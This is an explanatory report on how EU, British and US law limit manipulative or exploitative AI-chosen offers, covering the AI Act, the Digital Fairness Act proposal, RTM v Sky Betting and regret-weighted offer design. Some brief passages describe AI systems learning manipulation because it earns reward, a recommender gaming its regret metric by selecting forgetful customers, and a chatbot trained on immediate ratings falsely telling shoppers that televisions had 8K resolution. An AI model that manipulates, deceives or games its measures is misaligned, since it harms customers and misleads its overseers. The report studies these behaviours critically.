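Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025. Two of the bans, on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities, can apply to offers. Both cover companies that sell AI systems as well as companies that use them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the bans.

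An AI system breaks the law only if it meets every condition in one of these columns:

| | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a different one | Materially distorts their behaviour |
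| Harm | Significant harm, which has happened or is reasonably likely | The same |

There must also be a plausible causal link between the method, the changed behaviour and the harm.

The Commission describes **manipulative techniques** as those designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. They are usually hidden but don't have to be. The ban also protects people who know that someone is trying to influence them but can't resist. Philosophers disagree about whether a casino manipulates a gambler by openly offering a bonus after a loss, but under the AI Act, making the offer openly doesn't rule out manipulation.

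The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission, citing the paper by Carroll and colleagues on manipulation by AI systems, notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because they earn a higher reward when people rate its behaviour. An offer recommender that learns by itself that bonuses work after losses could therefore fall under the ban. However, the Commission would exempt a system whose manipulation is merely incidental if its provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

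**Lawful persuasion.** Advertising and personalising it to people's preferences aren't manipulative in themselves. According to the European Commission, persuasion is open about how it works, gives people accurate information and leaves them able to judge it. It should also benefit both sides. A system is manipulative if it secretly infers customers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy.

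If we take this description literally, few personalised offers are pure persuasion, because companies rarely tell customers that software chose a plan partly for its profit margin. But such an offer is illegal only if it also impairs the customer's decision and is likely to cause significant harm.

To assess an offer's effect on behaviour, authorities normally consider an average member of the targeted group, as in consumer law. When the manipulation is highly personalised, they may instead examine its effect on a particular person. The individual test suits an offer recommender much better, since it may have chosen the offer precisely because the customer differs from the average.

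The exploitation ban doesn't separately require that the system impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that their vulnerability already reduces this ability.

Protected groups include people in a "specific social or economic situation", which includes extreme poverty and can include temporary conditions such as unemployment or heavy debt. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can experience it, though a system that exploits it may still break the ban on manipulation. The legal definition of vulnerability is thus narrower than the everyday one, which would include being exhausted or recently bereaved.

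The Commission's main example of an illegal offer is a predatory loan. An algorithm advertises it to people who live in low-income postcodes and are in serious financial trouble, exploits their possible despair and causes them significant financial harm. The exploitation ban doesn't cover targeting by broad variables such as a person's phone model, the size of their city or how much they travel. These variables may reflect income in general, but they don't identify people in a specific vulnerable situation.

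Many features in a customer profile fall between a postcode and a phone model as proxies for hardship. In the earlier bank example, customers who often checked their balance were much more likely than others to be desperately short of money, but most of them weren't. The guidelines set no numerical threshold for when a feature counts as a proxy. Being short of money for a week may also be too brief or too common to count as a specific economic situation.

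To judge whether harm is significant, the Commission suggests considering how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small harms can add up, but the effect on each person must still be significant, so taking €5 from each of a million customers would not break the ban.

This part of the Act therefore allows manipulative systems that are not likely to cause significant harm. Consumer law still applies to them, and it has no such threshold.

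### A newspaper plan, a loan and an insurance policy

Suppose a newspaper's recommender offers trials that renew automatically to readers who are unlikely to cancel. The full price is €19.99 a month, and a typical reader forgets about the subscription for six months, losing about €120. The exploitation ban doesn't apply, because forgetful people are not a protected group. The manipulation ban probably doesn't either, because €120 is unlikely to count as significant harm for most people.

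Consumer law may still forbid the offer. If the newspaper hides the renewal in small print, it misleads readers by leaving out something they need to know. If it states the renewal clearly, the offer is probably legal, even though the recommender chose these readers because they are forgetful. It could still be illegal if their forgetfulness came from a condition such as dementia and the newspaper should have foreseen this.

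A high-cost loan is the most likely of the three to break the AI Act. A lender's system that maximises acceptance might learn to offer €1,000 loans to heavily indebted people in poor districts. Each loan costs €600 in interest and fees, and many borrowers have to take out another loan to repay it. These people belong to a protected group, the harm is serious, and the offer closely resembles the Commission's example.

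The lender may have a defence if nobody told the system to look for people in debt. The Act covers harmful effects as well as intentions, but the Commission says that a system whose training data makes it unintentionally biased against poor people does not automatically exploit them. This defence fails if the lender deliberately targeted them or used close proxies such as postcodes. It also fails if the lender knew that its system unlawfully discriminated against them and was likely to cause them significant harm, but didn't correct it. An investigator would therefore want the lender's internal reports as well as a list of the features the system uses.

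A cheap loan to the same people can be legal if it saves them a larger overdraft fee, because it then does no significant harm. A bank may also use a customer's financial situation to protect them, as in the rule that kept Miranda, who was in debt, from being offered a rewards card.

The Commission also gives the example of an insurance system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity to sell them unnecessary policies. Using age as an input isn't enough to make an offer illegal, since a retired person who travels may want travel insurance. But an insurer's system might find that customers over 75 often buy a second policy, at €15 a month, for repairs they are already insured against. Each would lose €180 a year, which may be significant harm for someone on a small pension, and the Commission sets a lower threshold for vulnerable people. The case for significant harm is much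 stronger if the same customer buys five such policies.

Consumer law might stop the insurer more easily than the AI Act. An authority could argue that the sale misled an average member of this group, without having to decide whether €180 is significant harm. It could make the same argument if a sales agent had picked the customers from a paper list, although the AI Act wouldn't apply in that case.

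### Low-risk systems and later changes to the Act

Most marketing software faces few other requirements under the AI Act. In a 2023 study of the draft law, the German organisation appliedAI classed 13 of 14 marketing and sales systems as low-risk and couldn't clearly classify the other one. The class depends mainly on what a system is for. The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, for example, but not recommending a newspaper plan. A system classed as low-risk can still break the bans in Article 5 through the way it treats people.

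The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), it postpones the rules on high-risk systems. It also adds new bans to Article 5 from 2 December 2026. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, points out that the guidelines of February 2025 don't cover these bans.

There has been little time to see how the original bans work. According to a 2026 review published by the Council of the EU, member states were still designating the authorities responsible for the Act after the August 2025 deadline.

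### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a new consumer law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which each of the 27 member states now implements through its own law, and put the same basic rules into a regulation that applies directly in all of them. A new chapter would add more specific duties for digital businesses.

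Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the Act's title is misleading, because the basic rules would still cover unfair practices offline. A company couldn't escape them by having a call-centre agent read out the software's offer.

Article 5(3) would change who counts as vulnerable. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) quotes the new list as disability, age, credulity, or a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The wording about misfortune or circumstance comes from the existing rules on aggressive practices.

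Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that "being vulnerable is no longer enough", and argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how people respond to commercial pressure. Both have a point, because the new wording adds circumstances that the current list leaves out, but only grave ones. It would probably cover a customer who has just lost a spouse, but probably not one who is too tired to compare prices at midnight.

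Article 10 would forbid online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer law or the GDPR covers. The new rule would apply to every trader with a website or app, including newspapers and banks.

The proposal also lists ten deceptive designs that would always be illegal, and the Commission could add others later. These include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. These bans could directly affect retention offers. A company might be allowed to show one discount on its cancellation page, but not to use a recommender that produces a new offer each time the customer clicks "cancel".

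The proposal also contains rules on subscriptions. Even in a critical commentary, *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A Missed Opportunity"), Dachwitz (2026) credits the Commission with better protection against subscription traps. The ban on complicated refusals would mainly help people who notice an unwanted subscription and try to leave.

Article 12 would forbid traders from advertising based on profiling when they know "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor, or when they use specially protected data, such as data about health or religion. The Digital Services Act already sets such limits for online platforms, and Article 12 would extend them to other traders.

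Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, companies could still target adults by most other characteristics. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, a German article critical of the proposal, notes that these include being poor or shopping compulsively. Meineck would rather ban tracking and profiling for advertising altogether, and let companies match advertisements to the page or app where they appear.

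**Personalised prices.** EU law already requires online sellers to tell consumers when they have personalised a price by automated means. Article 13 would also forbid personalised pricing based on profiling if it is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. A shop could still charge other adults more because they seem rich.

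The requirement of reasonable certainty matters a lot for machine-learned prices. Suppose the bank in the earlier example charged frequent balance checkers a higher interest rate. It would know that 40% of them were desperately short of money, but it wouldn't be reasonably certain about any particular person. It might therefore avoid the ban while overcharging a group that included most of the people in trouble.

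Traders wouldn't have to process extra personal data to find out which customers are minors or vulnerable. This protects customers' privacy, but it also lets a company avoid the knowledge that would make its prices illegal.

### The advertising ban that the Commission left out

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission preferred a wider ban in its impact assessment, on any personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't contain it. Meineck's account of what Article 12 would forbid also includes no such ban, though only the blog reports the Commission's preference.

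The omission is surprising because the European Commission lists the exploitation of vulnerabilities through online profiling among the problems behind the proposal. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, had earlier reported that the Commission's concerns included advertising that uses information about a person's emotional or financial distress. Under the published text, a lender could comply with Article 12 while advertising costly loans to adults whose spending suggests they are desperate.

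Such advertising could still be illegal under the general rules, but an authority would have to show in each case that it was misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair. A breach of the new chapter would automatically count as unfair. A specific ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would therefore have spared the authority much of this work, though someone would still have had to prove the exploitation.

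### What consumer groups, companies and academics want

BEUC, the consumer organisation, had asked for a ban on any personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities. It also wanted companies to keep personalised offers off unless people asked for them. This opt-in rule would limit offer recommenders far more than anything in Articles 12 and 13, and would stop useful offers from reaching people who never change their settings.

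BEUC wanted to prevent pricing based on tracking or profiling, except for reductions. The exception would be easy to abuse. A shop that wants to charge some customers €10 and others €12 could set the official price at €12 and give the first group a personal discount of €2.

Albert, Sax and Helberger, writing for the DSA Observatory (2026), had proposed changing the general clause instead. Under their version, a company would fail in its professional duties if it exploited a consumer's "digital vulnerability", or the advantage it has from knowing and controlling much more than the consumer. This could cover forms of exploitation that nobody has thought of yet, but it would leave companies less certain about which offers are legal.

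Industry groups opposed any new law. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital fairness* (2025), a submission from a technology trade association, argues that existing laws already cover manipulative design, false urgency and subscription traps, and that the EU should enforce them. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often forbids deceptive design, but replies that the practices have spread anyway and that regulators need clear bans because proving unfairness case by case has worked badly.

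Others objected specifically to rules about vulnerability. Osborne Clarke considers the existing standards for average and vulnerable consumers flexible enough, and warns that new ones could cause confusion about which applies. CIPL (2026), a think tank on data policy, argues that such rules would overlap with the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. This is a good argument about health data, which both laws already protect, but a much weaker one about debt or forgetfulness, which aren't specially protected data.

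Dachwitz mainly objects that the proposal hardly touches the trade in personal data, in which companies sort people into categories as specific as gambling addiction. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026), published two weeks before the proposal, found that much of the innovation in online advertising conflicts with the aims of EU law on privacy and fairness. It warned that growing use of AI could make the conflict worse.

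The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, as Domínguez de Olazábal reports. This total includes the value of lost time and covers the whole proposal, from video games to influencers, so it doesn't measure the effect of the rules on personalised advertisements and prices alone.

### Fines and the next steps

The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for infringements that affect consumers across much of the EU. In cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if the turnover is unknown. The Commission's power to enforce the rules itself is new. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this power is the main reason for turning the directive into a regulation,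 since the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

Member states could continue to set stricter rules for financial services. A country could therefore restrict the marketing of high-cost loans more than the EU does.

The proposal isn't law yet. When the Commission published it, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, had taken a position. Both must agree on the text and can amend it, so the ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities could still return. The new rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, which is a short time to redesign so many websites and apps, according to the blog.

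## What protection do British and American law give?

British and American law both forbid companies from misleading customers and regulate subscriptions that renew automatically. Fewer rules limit which offer a company may choose for each customer, and most of those cover gambling or finance. One possible limit is the need for consent to marketing, which a recovered gambling addict has tested in a British case against the bookmaker Sky Betting and Gaming. He won in January 2025 and lost on appeal in April 2026, and part of the case is now before the UK Supreme Court.

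### How Sky Betting chose a problem gambler

The courts call the man RTM to protect his identity. According to the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), he argues that Bonne Terre, one of the two companies behind Sky Betting, unlawfully profiled him and sent him targeted marketing, and that this made him gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have. His claim covers roughly 2017 and 2018, and he had overcome his addiction by early 2019.

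Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports that Sky Betting kept around 500 data points on each customer and updated them continuously. RTM's lawyer said they included a customer's favourite time of day for gambling and whether they were "high value". The marketing team used this data to build propensity models, which estimate how likely a customer is to respond to an offer. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes one that predicted whether people who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them. Another predicted which bingo players would try side games. The company used customers' responses to monitor its campaigns, which the High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, called "something of a continuous feedback loop".

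RTM received no direct marketing for the first three months after he activated his account in April 2017. On 26 July the company recorded a change in his marketing preferences, and two days later the marketing began. He said he got two emails a day on average, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). The emails offered him bonuses and new products, or reminded him how much he could have won. When he stopped using the platform, the company was keen to "win back" a customer it had labelled "high-value", as The Guardian reported from documents in the case.

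Sky Betting also had a system that was supposed to stop marketing to people at high risk. It never stopped marketing to RTM, although he was spending all his wages. The judge found that the company had set the financial triggers at levels someone of his modest means couldn't realistically reach. For example, a trigger set at a loss of £5,000 in a month would catch a rich customer who loses a tenth of their income but miss someone who earns £2,000 and loses all of it. Sky Betting's witnesses accepted that some of the marketing team's most attractive customers might also be those most at risk of harm.

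RTM reportedly lost more than £45,000 over ten years, a much longer period than his claim covers, and he also gambled on other sites. No court has decided how much of this the marketing caused. After his first victory, barristers warned in 5 Essex Chambers' *Consent, gambling addiction, and the importance of the individual facts* (2025) that he might not recover substantial losses for this reason. As with uplift, the answer depends on what would have happened without the marketing. If comparable gamblers lost an average of £80 a week without emails and £100 with them, the emails would account for a fifth of the £100. A company that keeps a holdout group may have such figures, but they wouldn't show what one gambler would have done without the emails.

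### Can an addict consent to marketing?

Sky Betting said that RTM had agreed to the marketing. British data protection law, like the GDPR, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. RTM had clicked "accept and close" on a cookie notice when he activated his account. In March 2018 the company asked customers to agree to new terms. According to its records, he ticked every box on 6 April and chose to keep his marketing preferences. RTM couldn't remember doing this, and said that if he had, it would have been to make the text go away.

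Collins Rice ruled for RTM on 23 January 2025. She considered what he had understood and wanted, how freely he had decided whether to consent, and what evidence the company had. On her reading of the law, someone can choose not to read a privacy notice and still consent, provided the choice is really theirs. She accepted that RTM had wanted the marketing, and perhaps even craved it, but concluded that his consent came from the same uncontrolled craving as his gambling and so wasn't free enough. She thought the case might be finely balanced, and confined her decision to its facts and the practices of the time.

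The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned her decision on 21 April 2026. Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, held that consent is something a person does, typically ticking a box, and that a company doesn't have to prove what was in the person's mind. A court should ask, for example, whether the company explained clearly what it would do with the data and whether the tick related specifically to that use.

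He found support in an EU case about an online lottery that had ticked the consent box in advance. The EU's Court of Justice held that leaving a tick in place isn't consent, because the user has done nothing. The court didn't need to find out what any particular user was thinking.

"Freely given" was the hardest of the four conditions, since the GDPR says consent may be invalid if there is a "clear imbalance" between the two sides. Collins Rice had found one between Sky Betting and RTM, who could hardly resist its marketing. Warby held that the imbalance has to lie in the general relationship, such as that between an employer and its staff. He saw no imbalance between Sky Betting and its customers as a whole, and Sky Betting hadn't required RTM to accept marketing in order to gamble.

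His main practical argument was that no company could comply with the High Court's test, because however well it designed its forms, some customers would have an addiction it couldn't know about. Companies that sell alcohol would face the same problem, and so would even a company whose customer ticked a box because a blackmailer told them to. He also objected that the law generally holds adults with mental capacity to their unwise decisions, and that the High Court had treated the quality of consent as a matter of degree without saying how much was enough.

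Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had proposed a compromise in which a customer's vulnerability would count if the company knew or ought to have known about it. The court rejected this too, because it would mean investigating both the customer's and the company's state of mind, and the company might have to prove that it didn't know about the vulnerability. So even if a betting company knows that a customer is addicted, the customer can still give valid consent by ticking a box.

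The court also allowed the appeal because RTM had never argued that his addiction made his consent invalid, so Sky Betting hadn't had a fair chance to answer the point on which it lost. It also found that the High Court had put too much weight on cookies. Sky Betting accepted that its early method of getting consent to them was inadequate, but it had built its customer profiles mainly from people's own transactions. Better rules on cookies would therefore have done little to stop the offers that RTM complained about, and the same is true of any company that chooses offers from its own sales records.

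### Other arguments that RTM or someone else could use

Warby mentioned two ways the law might still protect vulnerable customers. If a customer tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely, a tick might no longer be "unambiguous". Data protection law also requires companies to use data fairly. A company might break this rule if it uses someone's data when it knows, or should know, that a disability or outside pressure has compromised their ability to choose. A court could then consider whether the company had broken the gambling regulator's code. These remarks don't bind other courts, because the appeal didn't depend on them.

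The argument about fairness is the more promising of the two for someone like RTM, because few people tell a company that they are addicted to its product, but the company may be able to detect the addiction from its own records. RTM's claim that Sky Betting used his data unfairly is still undecided, and so far he has based it on what the company's privacy notices said, not on what the company should have known about him.

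Sky Betting also said it had a legitimate interest in profiling customers, which can make profiling lawful without consent. But its lawyer accepted that a gambling company can't rely on such an interest to market to someone it has grounds to know is a problem gambler. The High Court did not decide whether Sky Betting had such grounds.

The Court of Appeal said the case would have to go back to the High Court, but wanted to hear more argument about which questions to send. RTM then appealed. The UK Supreme Court's case summary, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), records that the court gave him partial permission on 28 September 2026. It lists three issues, including whether consent is purely objective, but doesn't specify which the court will hear. The Court of Appeal's ruling on consent stands unless the Supreme Court changes it.

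Warby's reading fits the wording of the law well and avoids imposing a rule that no company could follow. But it leaves consent with the same weakness as acceptance probability. A ticked box shows that the customer agreed, as a sale shows that they accepted an offer, and neither shows whether they were able to judge what was good for them. Clearer forms help people who read them, but someone desperate to start gambling will tick even the clearest form, and will then be less likely than others to withdraw their consent.

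### Suing a company for carelessness

Gamblers have also sued companies for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care and so causing harm. These claims have largely depended on what the company knew. In December 2025 the Court of Appeal rejected a Mr Gibson's claim against the betting company Betfair, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025). He had hidden his gambling disorder and given Betfair financial information that suggested he could afford his losses. The trial judge also thought Gibson would probably have gambled elsewhere if Betfair had stepped in.

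The family of Luke Ashton, a Betfair customer who took his own life, lost a similar claim in November 2026. *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the High Court refused to turn the regulator's code into a duty of care that customers or their families could enforce in court. *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) quotes a legal expert who thinks the ruling narrows the circumstances in which a court will hold that a company knew about a customer's disorder.

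### British rules on gambling offers

The regulator, the Gambling Commission, can act where customers can't. Under rules that took effect in 2022 and 2023, online gambling companies must stop marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm, and must not let them take up new bonuses. A recommender therefore has to exclude these customers, even if they have agreed to marketing and would accept an offer.

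Each company defines in its own procedures what counts as a strong sign, so a company could repeat Sky Betting's mistake and set the level too high for people on low incomes. Since February 2025, companies have also had to check public records for signs such as bankruptcy once a customer's net deposits pass £150 in 30 days. But someone can spend all their wages on gambling without having gone bankrupt.

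Since May 2025, gambling customers have been able to choose which products they get marketing about and whether it comes by email, text or phone. In January 2026 the Commission also banned promotions that require people to try more than one type of gambling, such as a sports bet that earns free spins on a slot machine. Because the ban removes this kind of cross-sell for all customers, it doesn't depend on identifying the vulnerable ones.

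### Loans and insurance in Britain

The Consumer Duty may be the broadest British limit on the choice of offer. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, lenders and insurers, introduced it in July 2023 for products on sale and a year later for those no longer sold. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. The FCA's rules give examples of bad faith, such as exploiting people's emotions or biases to create demand for a product, or taking advantage of a customer's vulnerability in a way likely to harm them.

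The FCA's idea of vulnerability includes having little money to fall back on. Under the Consumer Duty, the lender whose system has learned to offer loans to people who check their balance many times a day must ask whether these loans foreseeably harm borrowers. It must also monitor how different groups of customers fare. To do both, it needs information that records of acceptances don't contain, such as how many borrowers later fall into arrears.

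Britain's Consumer Duty doesn't forbid firms from personalising offers or profiting from them. Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman, but they can't sue a firm just for breaking the duty. It covers only financial services, so it doesn't apply when a newspaper decides who gets a trial subscription.

Since January 2022, a narrower FCA rule has barred home and motor insurers from charging a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one. If a model predicts that Anna will renew without comparing prices, her insurer can't ask her for £400 while offering £300 to a new customer with the same risk. The insurer can still make this prediction, but it can't use it to raise her renewal price.

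### British subscription and consumer law

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced Britain's version of the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices in April 2025. It keeps the bans on misleading and aggressive practices but broadens the definition of vulnerability to include a person's circumstances as well as their age, health and credulity. Those circumstances could include bereavement or a shortage of money. The Competition and Markets Authority can now fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. An authority could use these rules against an offer that exploits someone's circumstances, but it would have to show that the offer was unfair and likely to change the customer's decision.

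The Act also contains detailed rules on subscriptions. Companies will have to:

- explain the main terms before a customer signs up
- send a reminder before a free or cheap trial turns into a full-price subscription, and regular reminders after that
- let people who signed up online cancel online, without unnecessary steps
- give customers 14 days to change their minds after a trial turns into a paid subscription

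The government first planned to start these rules in spring 2026, then postponed them until autumn 2026 at the earliest.

These rules would help many forgetful people. In the earlier streaming-trial example, reminders cut the average payment from €80 to €16. The company would then gain much less from giving trials to forgetful people. But the rules cover only how a company sells, renews and ends a subscription. A company that follows all of them may still offer trials to the people least likely to read its reminders.

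### Unfair and deceptive offers in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. If a company aims an offer at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The test covers what a company tells people or leaves out, so it doesn't cover an honest offer to someone who is likely to misuse the product.

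The unfairness test could reach such an offer. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone intended the harm. A small loss to each of many people can be substantial, so a system that took $5 from each of a million customers could be unfair in the United States, though the EU's AI Act wouldn't ban it. The second condition is the main obstacle, because a company will argue that people could have avoided the loss by declining the offer or cancelling the trial, and it will often be right if the terms were clear.

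Financial companies face a third test. Under a 2010 law, a practice is "abusive" if it takes unreasonable advantage of a customer's lack of understanding or inability to protect their own interests. This test describes exploitation better than either of the FTC's. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency created to enforce the law, has cut back its work sharply since early 2025, but state governments can enforce the law too.

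### Amazon Prime and online subscriptions

A separate federal law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, covers online subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels. The seller must disclose the important terms before taking payment details, get the customer's informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

The FTC used this law to sue Amazon in June 2023. It alleged that Amazon had signed up millions of people for its Prime membership without their informed consent and had deliberately made it hard to cancel. Amazon employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. In September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking people's billing details before disclosing all the terms of Prime. Amazon settled a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing.

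Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, for an estimated 35 million people. It also had to add a clear button for declining Prime and make cancelling easy. Automatic refunds of up to $51 went to people who had signed up through the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in a year. Low use therefore counted as a sign that someone hadn't meant to subscribe. Most subscription companies hold the same kind of data and could check it for unintended subscriptions before anyone sues them.

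The case does not limit whom Amazon may offer Prime to. The FTC also wrote a broader "click to cancel" rule in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. In December 2025 the FTC asked for public comments on a request to restart the rulemaking. California regulates cancellation more closely. Since July 2025, a company there may show a discount to someone cancelling online only if it also shows a prominent button to finish the cancellation.

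### Prices set from personal data

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies, including Mastercard and the consultancy McKinsey, to explain how they help businesses set prices with personal data. Its staff published their first findings in January 2025. The suppliers they studied had at least 250 clients, and their tools could use a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements. In one hypothetical example, a shop infers that someone is a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of their search results. The price of each thermometer stays the same, so a law that regulated only personalised prices would not cover this practice.

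The study created no new rules, and its findings don't show how often companies do such things or what this costs customers. Two of the five FTC commissioners objected to publishing the findings so early, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the agency's chair a few days later.

New York has gone further. Since November 2025, it has required most businesses that base a customer's price on that customer's personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." A federal judge had earlier dismissed retailers' claim that the notice violated their freedom of speech. The law doesn't limit the price itself, and the notice doesn't show whether customers are paying more or less than others. The law also exempts offers to existing subscribers below their contract price, so a newspaper needn't display the notice when it offers a discount to readers who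 are about to leave. Bills in California and Colorado would have banned some personalised prices, but neither became law in 2025.

State insurance regulators acted much earlier. Starting with Maryland in 2014, several told insurers not to raise a customer's premium just because a model predicts that the customer won't shop around. Like the FCA's rule on renewals, this limits how a company may use a prediction, even if it states the price openly.

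## How can a company optimise offers without exploiting its customers?

A company can change what it rewards the system for, restrict the data the system uses or the offers it may make, and check afterwards how the offers affected customers. The reward matters most, because a system that is rewarded when customers make mistakes tends to learn ways around the restrictions.

### Counting regret against a sale

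One way to change the reward is to predict how often customers will regret an offer and lower its score accordingly:

score = acceptance probability × (1 − λ × predicted regret)

Predicted regret is the share of buyers who will later wish they had refused, and λ is a number that the company chooses. Here are the scores of two offers at different values of λ:

| Offer | Acceptance | Predicted regret | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
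|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.12 | −0.06 |

A sale that the customer doesn't regret counts as 1, and a regretted sale counts as 1 − λ. Y scores higher when λ is below 0.625, and X scores higher when λ is above it. At λ = 1, regretted sales are worth nothing. Choosing X over Y then cuts sales from 300 to 200 per 1,000 customers, but raises the number of sales customers don't regret from 120 to 180. At λ = 2, each regretted sale cancels out one that isn't regretted, and making no offer is better than offering Y.

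The company has to decide for itself how bad a regretted sale is. With a single λ, a regretted €5 magazine counts as much as a regretted €600 loan, so a company that sells both should weight regret by how much the customer loses.

The formula works only as well as the company's measure of regret. If the company detects half of the regret for each offer, a λ of 1 works like a λ of 0.5, and the system picks Y again. The company could correct for this by doubling λ, but not if it detects a smaller share of the regret for some offers than for others. The system would then favour the offers whose regret the company tends to miss.

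### Ways to measure regret

Each of the usual measures misses some regret, and the company can lower each of them without helping customers:

| Measure | Why it can mislead | How it can fall without helping customers |
|---|---|---|
| Early cancellation | People forget to cancel, or leave for unrelated reasons | The company makes cancelling harder |
| Refunds | Many people don't know that they can get one | The company shortens the refund period |
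| Non-use | Insurance can be worth having without a claim, and addicts use a product too much | The company sends messages that prompt people to log in |
| Complaints | People who were misled may not know it | The system picks customers who rarely complain |
| Later surveys | Unhappy customers may not answer | The company asks before problems appear |

Even without a dishonest manager, a recommender that is penalised for every cancellation can learn to pick customers who forget to cancel, which lowers its recorded regret. Measuring use as well as cancellations helps, because someone who forgets to cancel a newspaper often doesn't read it either.

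A cancellation can also mean that the customer learned something useful. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports that a mobile company phoned 54,089 customers to recommend plans that would have cost them less in each of the previous three months. Only 828 accepted, and judging by the control group, the calls caused about 1,900 extra departures. Most of the extra leavers had therefore turned the promotion down, and some of them may have found a better deal elsewhere. A company that counts cancellations only among buyers would miss these customers.

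A company can ask customers about regret directly in surveys, which online platforms have used a lot. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already surveyed users about individual posts or videos. Surveying randomly chosen users is less biased than waiting for complaints. Because a platform can survey only a few people, it may train a model to predict what everybody else would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and actual answers, so the model explains about 4% of the variation. With a model this weak, a company couldn't tell which customers will regret a purchase, but it could still compare offers by averaging the answers it receives about each one.

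### Training a chatbot on hindsight

Customers can judge advice better once they know how the purchase turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this to train shopping chatbots. Each chatbot was given the prices and features of three products, and a larger language model played a shopper with a requirement, such as an 8K television. One chatbot was trained on the shopper's opinion of the advice at the end of the conversation. The other was trained on the opinion the larger model gave after simulating the purchase and revealing whether the product met the requirement.

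The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Its errors can favour the wrong product, but they don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots of both kinds on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate opinions | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
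| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |
| Value to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

On the last measure, an unsuitable product scores −1, buying nothing scores 0 and the cheapest suitable product scores 1. A company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate opinions said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

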